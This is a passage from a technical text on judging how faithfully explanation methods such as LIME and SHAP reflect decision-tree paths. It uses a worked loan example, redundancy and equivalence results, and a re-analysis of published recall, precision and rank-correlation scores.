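In *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths*, Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage (2022) used two of these ideas to build reference explanations for models that rank search results. One was the share of appearances. They describe the other as a change in impurity, and say that the weights plus a starting value add up to the model's prediction. That is true of changes in the average score but not of changes in variance. For the loan applicant, the changes in average score add up to −0.4, which added to the average of 0.5 gives the applicant's 0.1, while the variance reductions add up to 0.085. Anyone who reuses an "impurity" reference should check whether the code computes changes in average score or in variance.

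The choice of method can change the weights considerably. In Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage's worked example, a path tests four features once each, so every feature gets 0.25 by share of appearances, while the impurity weights run from −0.074 to 0.231. They warn that impurity weights favour features tested only deep in a tree and can undervalue a feature that the path tests many times with a small effect each time.

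Impurity reductions can also be negative, because a branch can be more mixed than the node above it. If 5% of all transactions are fraudulent but 50% of those on one branch are, the variance along that branch rises from 0.0475 to 0.25. The feature that helped most in finding the fraud then gets a weight of about −0.20.

The last two rows depend on the training data as well as on the tree. If four in five low-income applicants have high debt, the average score at the debt test is 0.16 instead of 0.25, and debt's change in average score shrinks from −0.15 to −0.06, even though the tree still runs the same tests on our applicant and returns the same score. Presence, share of appearances and position depend only on the tree and the input, so they are safer references for judging what the tree did.

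### Tests that made no difference to the decision

The applicant's path through the tree includes a split on debt, but the tree would have refused this applicant at any level of debt, because both low-income leaves are below 0.5. An explanation that gives low income as the only reason for the refusal therefore seems right, even though it leaves out a feature on the path.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, argued that this is a general problem with treating paths as explanations, and they developed the argument in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022). They start from a strict idea of what a reason is. A set of features $S$ is sufficient for the label of input $x$ if fixing those features at their values in $x$ guarantees the label:

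$$z_S=x_S\;\Rightarrow\;\hat f(z)=\hat f(x)\qquad\text{for every possible input } z.$$

The set is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. Checking one feature at a time is enough, because adding features to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient. Sufficiency here is stricter than the sufficiency Dasgupta and colleagues estimate, which is a probability over a population. A single exception disqualifies the set, even if no real person has that combination of feature values. A path is redundant if its features aren't a minimal sufficient reason.

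*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) gives a simple way to find a minimal sufficient reason. The procedure starts with the features on the path and tries dropping each in turn. If an input could then reach a leaf with a different label, the feature is put back. Otherwise it is left out for good. For the loan applicant, no approving leaf can be reached with low income alone, so debt stays out. Dropping income as well would let an input reach both approving leaves, so income stays in. On a tree with 1,203 nodes and 401 features, the procedure took 1.7 seconds.

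The same procedure removes juvenile crimes from the reoffending example, because the tree predicts that a 20-year-old with two priors will reoffend whether or not they have any juvenile crimes. Someone who read the whole path as the explanation would count "no juvenile crimes" as a reason for predicting reoffending.

Better training can't always prevent this. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. A tree has to check the signs one at a time, and whatever the order, an applicant who lacks one sign moves on to the next. An applicant whose only warning sign is the last one checked therefore has a path with ten features, although that sign alone guarantees refusal. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree that represents such a rule exactly, even the smallest, has a path like this.

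They also found plenty of redundancy in trees learned from real data. They used two programs, Interpretable AI, which they limited to a depth of six, and ITI, which often grew deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the first program's trees and 46.9% of those in the second's were redundant. These are Izza and colleagues' figures for four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Redundant paths, Interpretable AI | Redundant paths, ITI | Inputs on redundant paths, Interpretable AI | Inputs on redundant paths, ITI |
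|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 33% | 75% | 25% | 91% |
| COMPAS | 17% | 66% | 8% | 43% |
| German credit | 38% | 46% | 10% | 13% |
| Mushroom | 80% | 50% | 44% | 31% |

The last two columns count every possible combination of feature values equally, so the share of real people or mushrooms on redundant paths could be quite different. Even in four trees from the OSDT and GOSDT programs, which were designed to be as small and accurate as possible, between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant. One of these trees, for tic-tac-toe positions, has a path with five tests, three of which are unnecessary.

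An evaluator could use minimal sufficient reasons instead of paths as the reference, but the same prediction may have many of them. In a tree for an insurance dataset, Izza and colleagues found a path of length ten that contained 39 minimal sufficient reasons, each with two to four features. The order in which the procedure tries to drop features determines which one it finds. Scoring an explanation against an arbitrary one of the 39 would be unfair, so the evaluator would have to accept any of them.

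Whether a feature is redundant also depends on which output the explanation is about. If it is about the score of 0.1 rather than the refusal, low income and high debt are both necessary, because low debt would have given 0.4. The path is then the minimal sufficient reason. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the explanation method received scores or labels before calling debt redundant. LIME and SHAP usually work with scores, and treating debt as irrelevant here would be a mistake for them.

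Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. This is a fair objection to showing people a whole path, but a weaker one to using the path as a reference for internal fidelity, because the tree did run every test on the path, including the redundant ones.

### Features that the path leaves out

A path shows how the tree classified one input, but people who are refused often want to know what would have led to approval. Izza and colleagues call the answer a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features such that changing only those features can change the label. They point out that this set can include features the path never tests.

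This doesn't happen with our applicant, for whom a higher income alone would bring approval. But suppose the lender approves only scores of 0.8 or more, and take an applicant with low income, high debt and short employment. The path is still income, then debt. Either low income or short employment is enough to guarantee refusal, because only people with high incomes and long employment score that high. This applicant would have to change both to be approved. The path therefore leaves out employment, even though it helps determine both what guarantees refusal and what would have to change, and includes debt, which is irrelevant to both.

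In later work, Izza and colleagues consider only features on the path, which excludes reasons like short employment, since a reason from elsewhere in the tree gives little insight into that path. This restriction makes sense for shortening a path, but it can't help decide whether the path was the right reference.

Shapley values raise the same issue for scores. If every combination of answers is equally likely, our original applicant's long employment has a Shapley value of +0.0375, although it isn't on the path. Homeownership never changes the expected score, so only the order in which the other three answers become known matters, and there are six such orders. The table shows how much each answer changes the expected score in each order.

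| Order in which the answers become known | Income | Debt | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, employment | −0.25 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Income, employment, debt | −0.25 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Debt, income, employment | −0.325 | −0.075 | 0 |
| Debt, employment, income | −0.4 | −0.075 | +0.075 |
| Employment, income, debt | −0.325 | −0.15 | +0.075 |
| Employment, debt, income | −0.4 | −0.075 | +0.075 |
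| Average (Shapley value) | −0.325 | −0.1125 | +0.0375 |

For the fifth row, the expected score is 0.5 before any feature is known. People with long employment average 0.25 if their income is low and 0.9 if it is high, so learning that employment is long raises the expected score to 0.575. Learning that income is low then lowers it to 0.25, and learning that debt is high lowers it to 0.1.

Employment makes a difference only in the three orders where it comes before income. Once income is known to be low, employment has no further effect, just as in the tree. The first row follows the tree's own order, and its entries are the changes in average score along the path. So the path weights and the Shapley values come from the same calculation, except that the path weights use only the tree's order and the Shapley values average over all orders.

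Marques-Silva and Ignatiev would probably call the +0.0375 for employment an error. They cite proofs that Shapley values as usually defined can give weight to features with no influence on a prediction and no weight to features that are critical to it, and they recommend against using values defined this way. One repair they describe replaces the expected score in the Shapley formula with 1 if the known features are sufficient for the label and 0 if they aren't. For our applicant's refusal, income then gets a value of 1 and every other feature gets 0. In the example with the stricter lender, income and employment get 0.5 each.

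The repaired values better show what guarantees a decision, but they ignore the difference between scores of 0.1 and 0.4. The ordinary values describe averages. Long employment raises the expected score of someone whose income is unknown, and +0.0375 correctly reflects that. It would be misleading only if someone took it to mean that long employment had raised this applicant's score. An evaluator who marks SHAP down for including employment is therefore penalising it for measuring something different, even if its arithmetic is perfect.

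### Trees that agree on everything except the path

The rebuilt loan tree, which tests employment first, gives every applicant the same score as the original but adds employment to our applicant's path.

*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner et al., 2025) shows that this isn't rare. Its simplest case is a tree that predicts yes only if two yes/no features are both true. The tree can test either feature first. If the features are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, the usual impurity-based importance for the whole tree gives the feature tested second twice the weight of the one tested first. Swapping the order reverses the ranking without changing any prediction. SHAP, LIME and permutation importance don't change, because they depend only on the predictions.

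They then counted how often equivalent trees occur among trees that fit real data almost equally well. They collected every tree of depth three or less whose training objective, a combination of error and size, was within 0.02 of the best. The third column leaves out trees with a final split where both branches lead to the same prediction.

| Dataset | All near-optimal trees | Without pointless splits | Different in their predictions |
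|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Even without pointless splits, 40% to 61% of the trees duplicate the predictions of another tree in the set. A training program typically returns one tree, and which of the duplicates it returns can be arbitrary. The evaluator's reference explanation may then be arbitrary too.

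Minimal sufficient reasons don't have this problem. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that two classifiers make the same predictions on every input if and only if they have the same minimal sufficient reasons. This holds only when the reasons may use any feature. For the second applicant under the stricter lender, the original tree's path contains one minimal sufficient reason, low income. The rebuilt tree's path also includes employment, so it contains two.

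An evaluator can measure how much this matters for a particular test by retraining the tree with different random seeds, finding the equivalent versions, and comparing their paths for the same input. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's method for checking equivalence compares each leaf of one tree with the differently labelled leaves of the other, and looks for an input that could reach both. It took 3.7 seconds for trees of 1,203 nodes. The method compares labels, so for a tree that returns scores the evaluator should treat each distinct score as a label, because two trees that agree on every refusal can still give different scores.

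### Choosing the reference

These are the answers for our original applicant, with the original cutoff of 0.5:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Reference | Features |
|---|---|---|
| What did the tree test? | Decision path | Income, debt |
| What guaranteed the refusal? | Minimal sufficient reason for the label | Income |
| What guaranteed a score of 0.1? | Minimal sufficient reason for the score | Income, debt |
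| What change would bring approval? | Contrastive explanation | Income |
| How did each answer move the score from the average? | Shapley values | Income, debt, employment |

Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage defend the path by arguing that nothing else inside a tree controls its score, so an accurate explanation must treat the path features as important. They are right that changing other features cannot change the score while the path features keep their values. But a path feature need not be important, because a redundant test may have no bearing on the decision, and an equivalent tree may not contain it.

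A better defence is that internal fidelity concerns the computation the model performed, and equivalent trees perform different computations. The difference can have practical effects. McTavish and colleagues point out that a tree can fail to return a prediction because a value is missing, even when that value couldn't affect the result. If our applicant's employment record were missing, the original loan tree would still return 0.1, while the rebuilt tree would stop at its first test. An engineer who wants to know why one system failed and the other didn't needs the paths, because the two trees make identical predictions on complete applications. The order of tests also determines which information a lender has to collect, and perhaps pay for, before deciding.

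The path is therefore a sound reference for which features this tree used, but a poor one for what would reverse a decision, and it can be unfair to methods that use only the model's outputs. Since small trees are easy to analyse, an evaluator can compute the other references alongside the path and check whether they change the result. For the loan applicant, the references differ only on debt and employment. By all of them, an explanation is wrong if it omits income or names homeownership.

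## Scoring the overlap between an explanation and the decision path

A decision path gives an evaluator a set of features, whereas an attribution gives every feature a number, however small. To compare the two, the evaluator ranks the features by the absolute size of their attributions and keeps the top $k$. If $T$ is the set of path features and $E_k$ the set of features kept, then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|T\cap E_k|}{|T|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|T\cap E_k|}{k},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,|T\cap E_k|}{|T|+k}.$$

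Recall is the share of path features that the explanation includes, and precision is the share of included features that lie on the path. F1 combines them and is low if either one is low. The evaluator computes the scores for each input and then averages them across inputs.

The refused applicant's path features are income and debt. The linear surrogate fitted to all sixteen possible applicants gives income a weight of 0.5, debt and employment 0.15 each, and homeownership zero. Its scores depend heavily on $k$:

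| $k$ | Features named | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Income, debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Income, employment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Income, debt, employment | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 4 | All four | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The table has two rows for $k=2$ because debt and employment tie for second place. Software that breaks ties alphabetically would choose debt and report a perfect score, while software that breaks them differently might choose employment and report 0.5. The average over both orders, 0.75, is a fairer figure.

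The tie arises only because the surrogate gave all sixteen applicants equal weight. Suppose again that we multiply an applicant's weight by $w$ for each answer that differs from our applicant's. The best-fitting linear model then gives debt a coefficient of $0.3/(1+w)$ and employment $0.3w/(1+w)$. At $w=0.5$ these are 0.2 and 0.1, so a surrogate that gives more weight to applicants like ours ranks the right two features, income and debt, highest. The applicant's Shapley values also rank these two highest.

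The choice of $k$ also limits the maximum score. Recall can't exceed $k/|T|$ if the path has more than $k$ features, and precision can't exceed $|T|/k$ if it has fewer. Since paths differ in how many features they use, no single $k$ allows a perfect score on both measures for every input. An evaluator could set $k=|T|$ separately for each input, which makes recall, precision and F1 equal. This is a good way to test a ranking, but somebody reading an explanation of a black box won't know how many features to look at.

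### What guessing would score

An explanation that picks $k$ of $d$ features at random includes each path feature with probability $k/d$. Its expected recall is therefore $k/d$ regardless of path length, and its expected precision is $|T|/d$ for any $k$. For our applicant with $k=2$, both are 0.5.

An evaluator can subtract this baseline and rescale the result, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect explanation scores 1:

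$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}.$$

The surrogate's average recall of 0.75 becomes 0.5.

A constant explanation, which names the same features for every input, is a harder baseline to beat than random guessing. Every path starts at the root, so always naming only the root feature (income, in the loan tree) gives perfect precision. Always naming income and debt gives a recall of 1 for low-income applicants and 0.5 for high-income ones, or 0.75 on average if the two groups are the same size. A local explanation should do better than the best constant one, which an evaluator can easily find by counting how often each feature appears on a path.

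### Keeping ten features, or half of them

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the original version of this test when they introduced LIME. They used two sets of 2,000 product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs. They trained a decision tree and a sparse logistic regression on 1,600 reviews from each set to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and limited each model to at most ten features per review. Those features were the reference. For each of the 400 remaining reviews in each set, they took ten words from each explanation and calculated recall.

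LIME's average recall was over 90% for both models on both datasets, well above that of a method that approximates the whole classifier and takes the gradient of that approximation. Another method removed the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changed. It did about as well as the gradient method on logistic regression but much worse on trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's output.

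The theory supports a high recall for LIME on trees like these. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that for a simple tree that checks for particular words, LIME gives large weights to the words that determine the prediction and nearly zero weight to the others. Words near the root get more weight than words further down, so the deeper words are most likely to drop out of a short list. But *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that badly chosen parameters can make LIME miss important features.

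Ribeiro and colleagues did not report precision, and recall alone leaves it wide open. The two are linked by

$$\text{precision}=\text{recall}\times\frac{|T|}{k}.$$

If a model used ten words for a review and LIME's ten-word explanation included nine of them, recall and precision were both 90%. If the model used three words and LIME found all three, recall was 100% but precision was only 30%, because the other seven words in the explanation were wrong. The recall expected by chance also depends on how many distinct words the review contains. Ten random words would include about 10% of the reference words in a review with 100 distinct words, but half of them in a review with 20. Ribeiro and colleagues sensibly included random selection among the methods they compared.

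Anyone repeating the test on text has to decide whether the reference should include absent words. A tree may classify a review partly because the review doesn't contain "boring", which puts "boring" on the path. LIME explains a text by deleting words from it, so its explanation can't include a word that isn't there. If the reference includes absent words, LIME will miss them however well it works.

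Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, used a more generous cut-off, counting how many path features were in the top half of each explanation. A random ranking would place about half of them there. Their explanation method, LMTE, generates realistic synthetic records around an input and fits them with a linear model tree, a decision tree with a separate linear model in each leaf. They tested it on shallow decision trees trained on three medical datasets.

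| Dataset | LIME recall | LMTE recall | LIME, rescaled | LMTE, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Heart disease | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Lahiri and Edakunni describe the recall of both methods as high, but their results look weaker after rescaling (last two columns). On the breast cancer data, both methods score only about halfway between guessing and perfect. This cut-off also makes high precision impossible on short paths. If a tree tests three of thirty features and the explanation names fifteen, precision can't exceed 0.2.

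LMTE led narrowly on two datasets and lost clearly on the third, but its lead in external fidelity was larger. On three other datasets, its surrogate matched a random forest's labels 95% to 97% of the time, compared with 87% or 88% for LIME's, although each method was scored on its own synthetic neighbourhood.

### Different cut-offs for recall and precision

Velmurugan and colleagues adapted the test to tables of data, where the number of features varies too much for a fixed limit of ten. They trained one decision tree on each of six public datasets, three for classification and three for regression, and tested LIME and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP designed for trees. For each input, they followed these steps:

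1. Take the distinct features on the decision path as the reference.
2. Generate ten explanations and average each feature's weight.
3. Rank the features by absolute weight.
4. For recall, keep as many features as there are tests on the tree's longest path. If that is more than the number of features in the dataset, keep two-thirds of the features.
5. For precision, keep only features whose weights fall in the top quartile of the weight distribution. This may be far fewer than a quarter of the features.

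The table shows their results. They did not publish a chance baseline, so the fourth column gives $k/d$, calculated from the rule in step 4 and the sizes of their datasets and trees.

| Dataset | Features | Longest path | Chance recall | LIME recall | SHAP recall | LIME precision | SHAP precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.894 | 0.972 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.855 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
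| Adult census | 104 | 17 | 0.16 | 0.756 | 0.992 | 0.958 | 0.850 |
| Boston housing | 13 | 19 | 0.67 | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.817 | 0.932 |
| Bike sharing | 12 | 19 | 0.67 | 0.803 | 0.822 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Student results | 58 | 28 | 0.48 | 0.802 | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.995 |

LIME's recall ranges from 0.756 on Adult to 0.998 on Diabetes. Velmurugan and colleagues conclude that recall falls as the number of features grows, and suggest that LIME's instability causes this. Rescaling recall against the baseline makes that conclusion less certain. LIME's rescaled recall on Adult is 0.71, higher than on Student results (0.62), Boston housing (0.65) or Bike sharing (0.41). Bike sharing has the lowest rescaled recall of the six datasets, although it has the second-fewest features.

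Comparisons within a dataset are safer, since both methods had the same $k$. LIME's explanations included far fewer path features than SHAP's on Adult and Student, the two datasets with the most features. That gap is real, but TreeSHAP had an advantage because it calculates its values from the tree's structure, whereas LIME has to estimate its weights from a limited number of queries.

On the breast cancer data, the recall scores of 0.855 and 0.852 are far above the 0.17 expected by chance, but a constant explanation could do about as well. The tree contains only six tests, so it can use at most six of the thirty features. An explanation that named the same five of those six for every patient, chosen at random, would have an expected recall of at least 5/6, or 0.83. Nearly all of the measured recall could therefore come from identifying which features the tree uses, regardless of the patient.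 The perfect precision is no more informative, because always naming only the root feature would also achieve it.

Excluding features that the tree never uses is still useful, and in theory LIME should be able to do it. Garreau and von Luxburg checked their proof about unused features on a smooth regression model that didn't use the last six of its features. Over 100 repetitions, LIME's weights for those six were zero apart from sampling noise. But a path also leaves out features that the tree uses for other inputs, like employment in the loan tree, and the proof doesn't cover those.

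Velmurugan and colleagues see a trade-off in their results, because on four of the six datasets the method with higher recall had lower precision. Some of these differences are tiny, such as LIME's 0.003 lead in recall on Boston housing. More importantly, recall was calculated from a long list and precision from a short one, so we can't tell from the two scores whether any one list is both complete and correct. The researchers did not calculate F1 from these results for the same reason.

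They did use a single list when they chose settings for a later phase of the study. They divided the weight distribution into ten bands and found that F1 was highest when they used between seven and nine of them. On Adult, LIME's recall was then 0.51 and its precision 0.72, for an F1 of 0.60. SHAP's recall was 0.73 and its precision 0.82, for an F1 of 0.77. Both methods scored considerably lower than with separate cut-offs.

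Averaging ten explanations removes much of the random variation, which helps when testing whether a method is right on average. But a refused applicant would normally receive a single explanation, and that can change from run to run. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same refusal by the same credit model twice, using different background samples to fill in unknown features, and the two lists of top three features had nothing in common. An evaluator who averages explanations should therefore also report the average score of the individual explanations.

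### A cut-off that usually keeps one feature

In 2023, the same group published a larger study of 14 datasets and 35 models: 14 decision trees, 7 logistic regressions, 7 linear regressions and 7 naive Bayes classifiers. It tested LIME, SHAP and two new additions, LINDA-BN and ACV. LINDA-BN fits a Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on one another, to samples close to the input. ACV fits a random forest to the model's predictions and looks for the smallest set of features that is very likely to preserve the prediction. LINDA-BN works only for classifiers, so there were 126 combinations of model and explainer.

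This time the researchers used the same list for recall and precision. They kept every feature with a weight of at least

$$\max-0.05\,(\max-\min),$$

where $\max$ and $\min$ are the largest and smallest absolute weights in an explanation averaged over five runs. ACV was an exception, since it already returns a set of features. These are the averages of the published results for the decision trees alone. The last column is a rank correlation, explained below.

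| Explainer | Trees | Precision | Recall | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 14 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| SHAP | 14 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| LINDA-BN | 7 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| ACV | 14 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The researchers read this as evidence that the features LIME and SHAP weight most heavily are relevant, but that other relevant features may be missing. The first conclusion is fair, but the second depends more on the cut-off than on the explainers. A feature in the top 5% of the range must have nearly as large a weight as the leading one, so the list usually contains only one feature. Our applicant's largest absolute Shapley value is 0.325, so the threshold is 0.309. Only income passes, giving a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, even though both features on the path rank highest by Shapley value.

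Four datasets appear in both studies with the same numbers of features and training records. The trees may not be identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference in recall.

| Dataset | LIME recall, 2021 | LIME recall, 2023 | SHAP recall, 2021 | SHAP recall, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.998 | 0.30 | 0.940 | 0.35 |
| Breast cancer | 0.855 | 0.43 | 0.852 | 0.43 |
| Adult census | 0.756 | 0.15 | 0.992 | 0.19 |
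| Student results | 0.802 | 0.56 | 0.990 | 0.57 |

On the Adult dataset, SHAP's explanations included nearly every feature on the decision path in the earlier study, but only about one in five in the later one. The two studies would lead readers to opposite conclusions about whether SHAP's explanations are complete.

The researchers chose 5% after trying ten cut-offs between 5% and 50% and comparing their F1 scores on the same 126 combinations they later reported. The cut-off made no difference in 38 combinations, and 5% gave the best F1 in 49 of the other 88. Choosing a setting on the data used for the final results tends to make those results look better than they would on new data. Choosing the cut-off on a separate set of models would have avoided this problem.

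Such a narrow cut-off also won because the researchers applied the same 5% rule to the weights of the linear and naive Bayes models, which have no decision path, to get their reference features. That usually leaves one reference feature to match with one named feature. When both sets have the same size, precision equals recall, and many of the published results fit this pattern. LIME's precision and recall on Diabetes were 0.53 and 0.54 for logistic regression, and both were 0.64 for naive Bayes. So when LIME scored 1.00 on both measures for logistic regression on Adult, it may only have identified the largest of 104 coefficients. A cut-off that works well for this task is a poor choice for decision paths, which usually have several features. In the 2021 study, which used only trees, the best F1 came from keeping 70–90% of the weight distribution. The two studies may have divided the weights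 differently, but the 2023 search stopped at 50%, so it couldn't have found a setting like that.

LINDA-BN has the opposite pattern, with high recall and low precision. The researchers explain that it often gives many features nearly the same weight, especially when the model is confident, so the 5% rule keeps many of them. For the decision tree on the Nursery data, which has 27 features, its recall was 1.00 and its precision was 0.04. An explanation that named all 27 features would get the same scores if the decision path contained only one.

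### Scoring the order of the features

Recall and precision ignore the order of the features. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines a stricter measure, rank agreement, which is the fraction of features that hold the same position in two lists of length $k$. With $d$ features in total, guessing scores $1/d$ on average, compared with $k/d$ for simple overlap. Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang, in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, calculated rank agreement for small neural networks that they could convert exactly into sets of linear models. With $k=5$ on the German credit data, the average for the most complex network was 0.128 for LIME and 0.188 for SHAP. Both averages are below one feature in five but above the 0.05 expected from guessing with 20 features.

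A rank correlation uses the complete order. The 2023 study used Kendall's tau-b, which looks at every pair of features and asks whether the explanation and the reference put them in the same order:

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-N_T)(N-N_E)}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $C$ is the number in the same order in both rankings, $D$ is the number in opposite orders, and $N_T$ and $N_E$ are the numbers of pairs tied in the reference and in the explanation. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and random orders score 0 on average.

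Ties complicate rank correlation here because every feature off the path has the same reference weight, zero. For our applicant, we rank the path features by position, with income first and debt second. The linear surrogate's tau-b is 0.8. The Shapley values put the path features in the right order but score only 0.91, because they differ for employment and homeownership, which are tied at zero in the reference.

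This penalty grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose a path uses five of 104 features. An explanation that ranks those five perfectly, but gives the other 99 weights that differ slightly from one another, has a tau-b of only 0.31. Sampling noise makes LIME's weights differ this way, while TreeSHAP gives exactly zero to every feature the tree never uses. This may explain part of the gap between LIME's 0.24 and SHAP's 0.59 on the Adult tree. An evaluator can reduce the problem by treating weights below a small threshold as zero, or by calculating the correlation over only the path features and reporting precision alongside it.

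Sun and colleagues use rank-biased overlap and a weighted version of Kendall's tau. Both measures give more weight to disagreements near the top of the list, so they suit readers who look mainly at the highest-ranked features. Rank-biased overlap compares the first feature in each list, then the first two, then the first three and so on, and averages the overlaps with decreasing weights.

### Scoring the weights

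Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage also scored the sizes of the attributions. They used their impurity and frequency weights to test two LIME-like explainers for models that rank search results. LIRME fits a sparse linear model to the document's predicted score, while EXS fits a support vector regression to how far that score falls below the best score for the same query. They explained the predictions of two models on 1,963 documents from the public MQ2008 dataset. One model was a decision tree of depth four, and the other was LambdaMART, which here combined three trees of depth 20.

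These are the average scores for LambdaMART. AUC measures how well one ranking separates the other's top five features from the rest, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Measure | LIRME, impurity | EXS, impurity | LIRME, frequency | EXS, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.567 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.595 |
| Spearman | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
| Euclidean similarity | 0.819 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.730 |

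The explanations look good by Euclidean similarity but barely better than guessing by AUC and Spearman correlation. It is not obvious what Euclidean similarity guessing would produce, so 0.819 is hard to interpret without scoring random attributions for comparison. For LambdaMART, EXS is slightly ahead of LIRME on AUC in Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage's published results, although they write that LIRME beat EXS on every measure. With standard deviations of about 0.09, the differences between the two methods are too small to matter much.

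Results for the single decision tree were somewhat better. EXS had an AUC of 0.697 and a Spearman correlation of 0.303 against the impurity weights. Here the choice of reference mattered more than the choice of explainer. Euclidean similarity was 0.825 for LIRME and 0.848 for EXS with impurity weights, but 0.610 and 0.626 with frequency weights.

AUC fell as the researchers increased the number of top features, which could easily happen even with a good explainer. A path through a tree of depth four tests at most four distinct features, so a reference list of the top five must include at least one untested feature, and a list of the top ten at least six. The order of those untested features is arbitrary, so no explanation can predict it.

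Cosine similarity also depends on the reference. For our applicant, the linear surrogate's cosine with the path is 0.846 if the reference records only which features are present, and 0.960 if it uses variance reduction. An explanation that includes only income scores 0.707 and 0.941 respectively, but its recall is 0.5 with either reference.

### Scoring every cut-off at once

Velmurugan and Ouyang (2024) note that fidelity tests adapted for tabular data are highly sensitive to the evaluation's parameters. For overlap scores, a simple remedy is to calculate precision and recall at every possible cut-off. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) does this by treating each distinct attribution value as a threshold, plotting precision against recall, and taking the area under the curve. It then normalises the area so that a positive score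 means better than random and 1 means perfect.

The method also needs no tie-break, since features with equal weights pass the threshold together. For our applicant, the linear surrogate has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 when only income passes. When debt and employment then pass together, its precision falls to 0.67 and its recall rises to 1. If the curve starts at a precision of 1, the area under it is 0.92. The Shapley values score 1. Random attributions would average roughly 0.5, the share of features on the path, so the surrogate's rescaled score is 0.83.

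An area still averages over list lengths that nobody will see. If a refusal notice always gives four reasons, the evaluator should also report precision and recall at $k=4$, since those scores matter to the applicant. Low recall needs checking before it is treated as a fault in the explanation, because some of the missing path features may appear only in redundant tests that had no effect on the decision.

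## Carrying the result over to a black box

On the decision tree for the Adult census data, SHAP's explanations included 99% of the path features, but SHAP might do much worse on a neural network. Velmurugan and colleagues warn that high fidelity to a simple transparent model doesn't imply high fidelity to a complex black box. A small tree uses a handful of features for each input, and its output changes in steps. A neural network may respond slightly to every feature, and in combinations that no short path could express. The 99% result also came from TreeSHAP, which needs a tree's structure and can't run on a neural network. The evaluator would instead have to use a version of SHAP that estimates its values from queries, and the tree result doesn't measure how good those estimates are.

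An evaluator can still use the tree to set up a test that also runs on the black box, or to check whether such tests work. The remaining option is to replace the tree with a transparent model that behaves more like the black box.

### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test changes the features that an explanation calls important and measures how far the model's output moves. It needs only queries, so it works on any black box. On the loan tree, we can change our applicant's answers and read off the result:

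| Answers changed | New approval score | Relative change in approval score | Relative change in refusal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Debt | 0.4 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Employment | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Homeownership | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Income and debt | 0.9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Income and employment | 0.6 | 5 | 0.56 |

The test correctly gives no credit for employment or homeownership alone. But changing both path features, income and debt, moves the score no further than changing income alone, so an explanation gets no credit for including debt. The size of the result also depends on which output is used, since the same change counts as 8 for approval and 0.89 for refusal.

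A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation is bad. Rahnama calls this another case of the blame problem and gives the example of a neural network that labels a photograph as an indigo bunting. Suppose an explanation correctly highlights the bird's body. If the evaluator blanks out the body and the network still predicts a bird, the explanation gets a poor score, although Rahnama would blame the network for its answer to a strange image. Blaming the network isn't quite right when measuring fidelity, because whatever the network outputs is its behaviour. However, the network may respond to the blanked image for reasons that played no part in its response to the original. Comparing an explanation with a decision path avoids this problem because it doesn't alter the input.

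### Calibrating the test on a tree

Velmurugan and colleagues obtained their recall and precision scores in phase 1 of a three-phase study. In phase 2 they used the same trees to choose the settings of a perturbation test. In phase 3 they applied the test to XGBoost models, which add up the outputs of many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

Text and images allow an evaluator to delete a word or blur a patch, but a model for tabular data will usually fill a gap with some other value. The researchers therefore replaced values instead of deleting them:

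1. Choose the features to change. They kept the bands of the weight distribution that had best matched the path features in phase 2. For classification this meant the top seven bands for LIME and eight for SHAP, and for regression the top nine for both.
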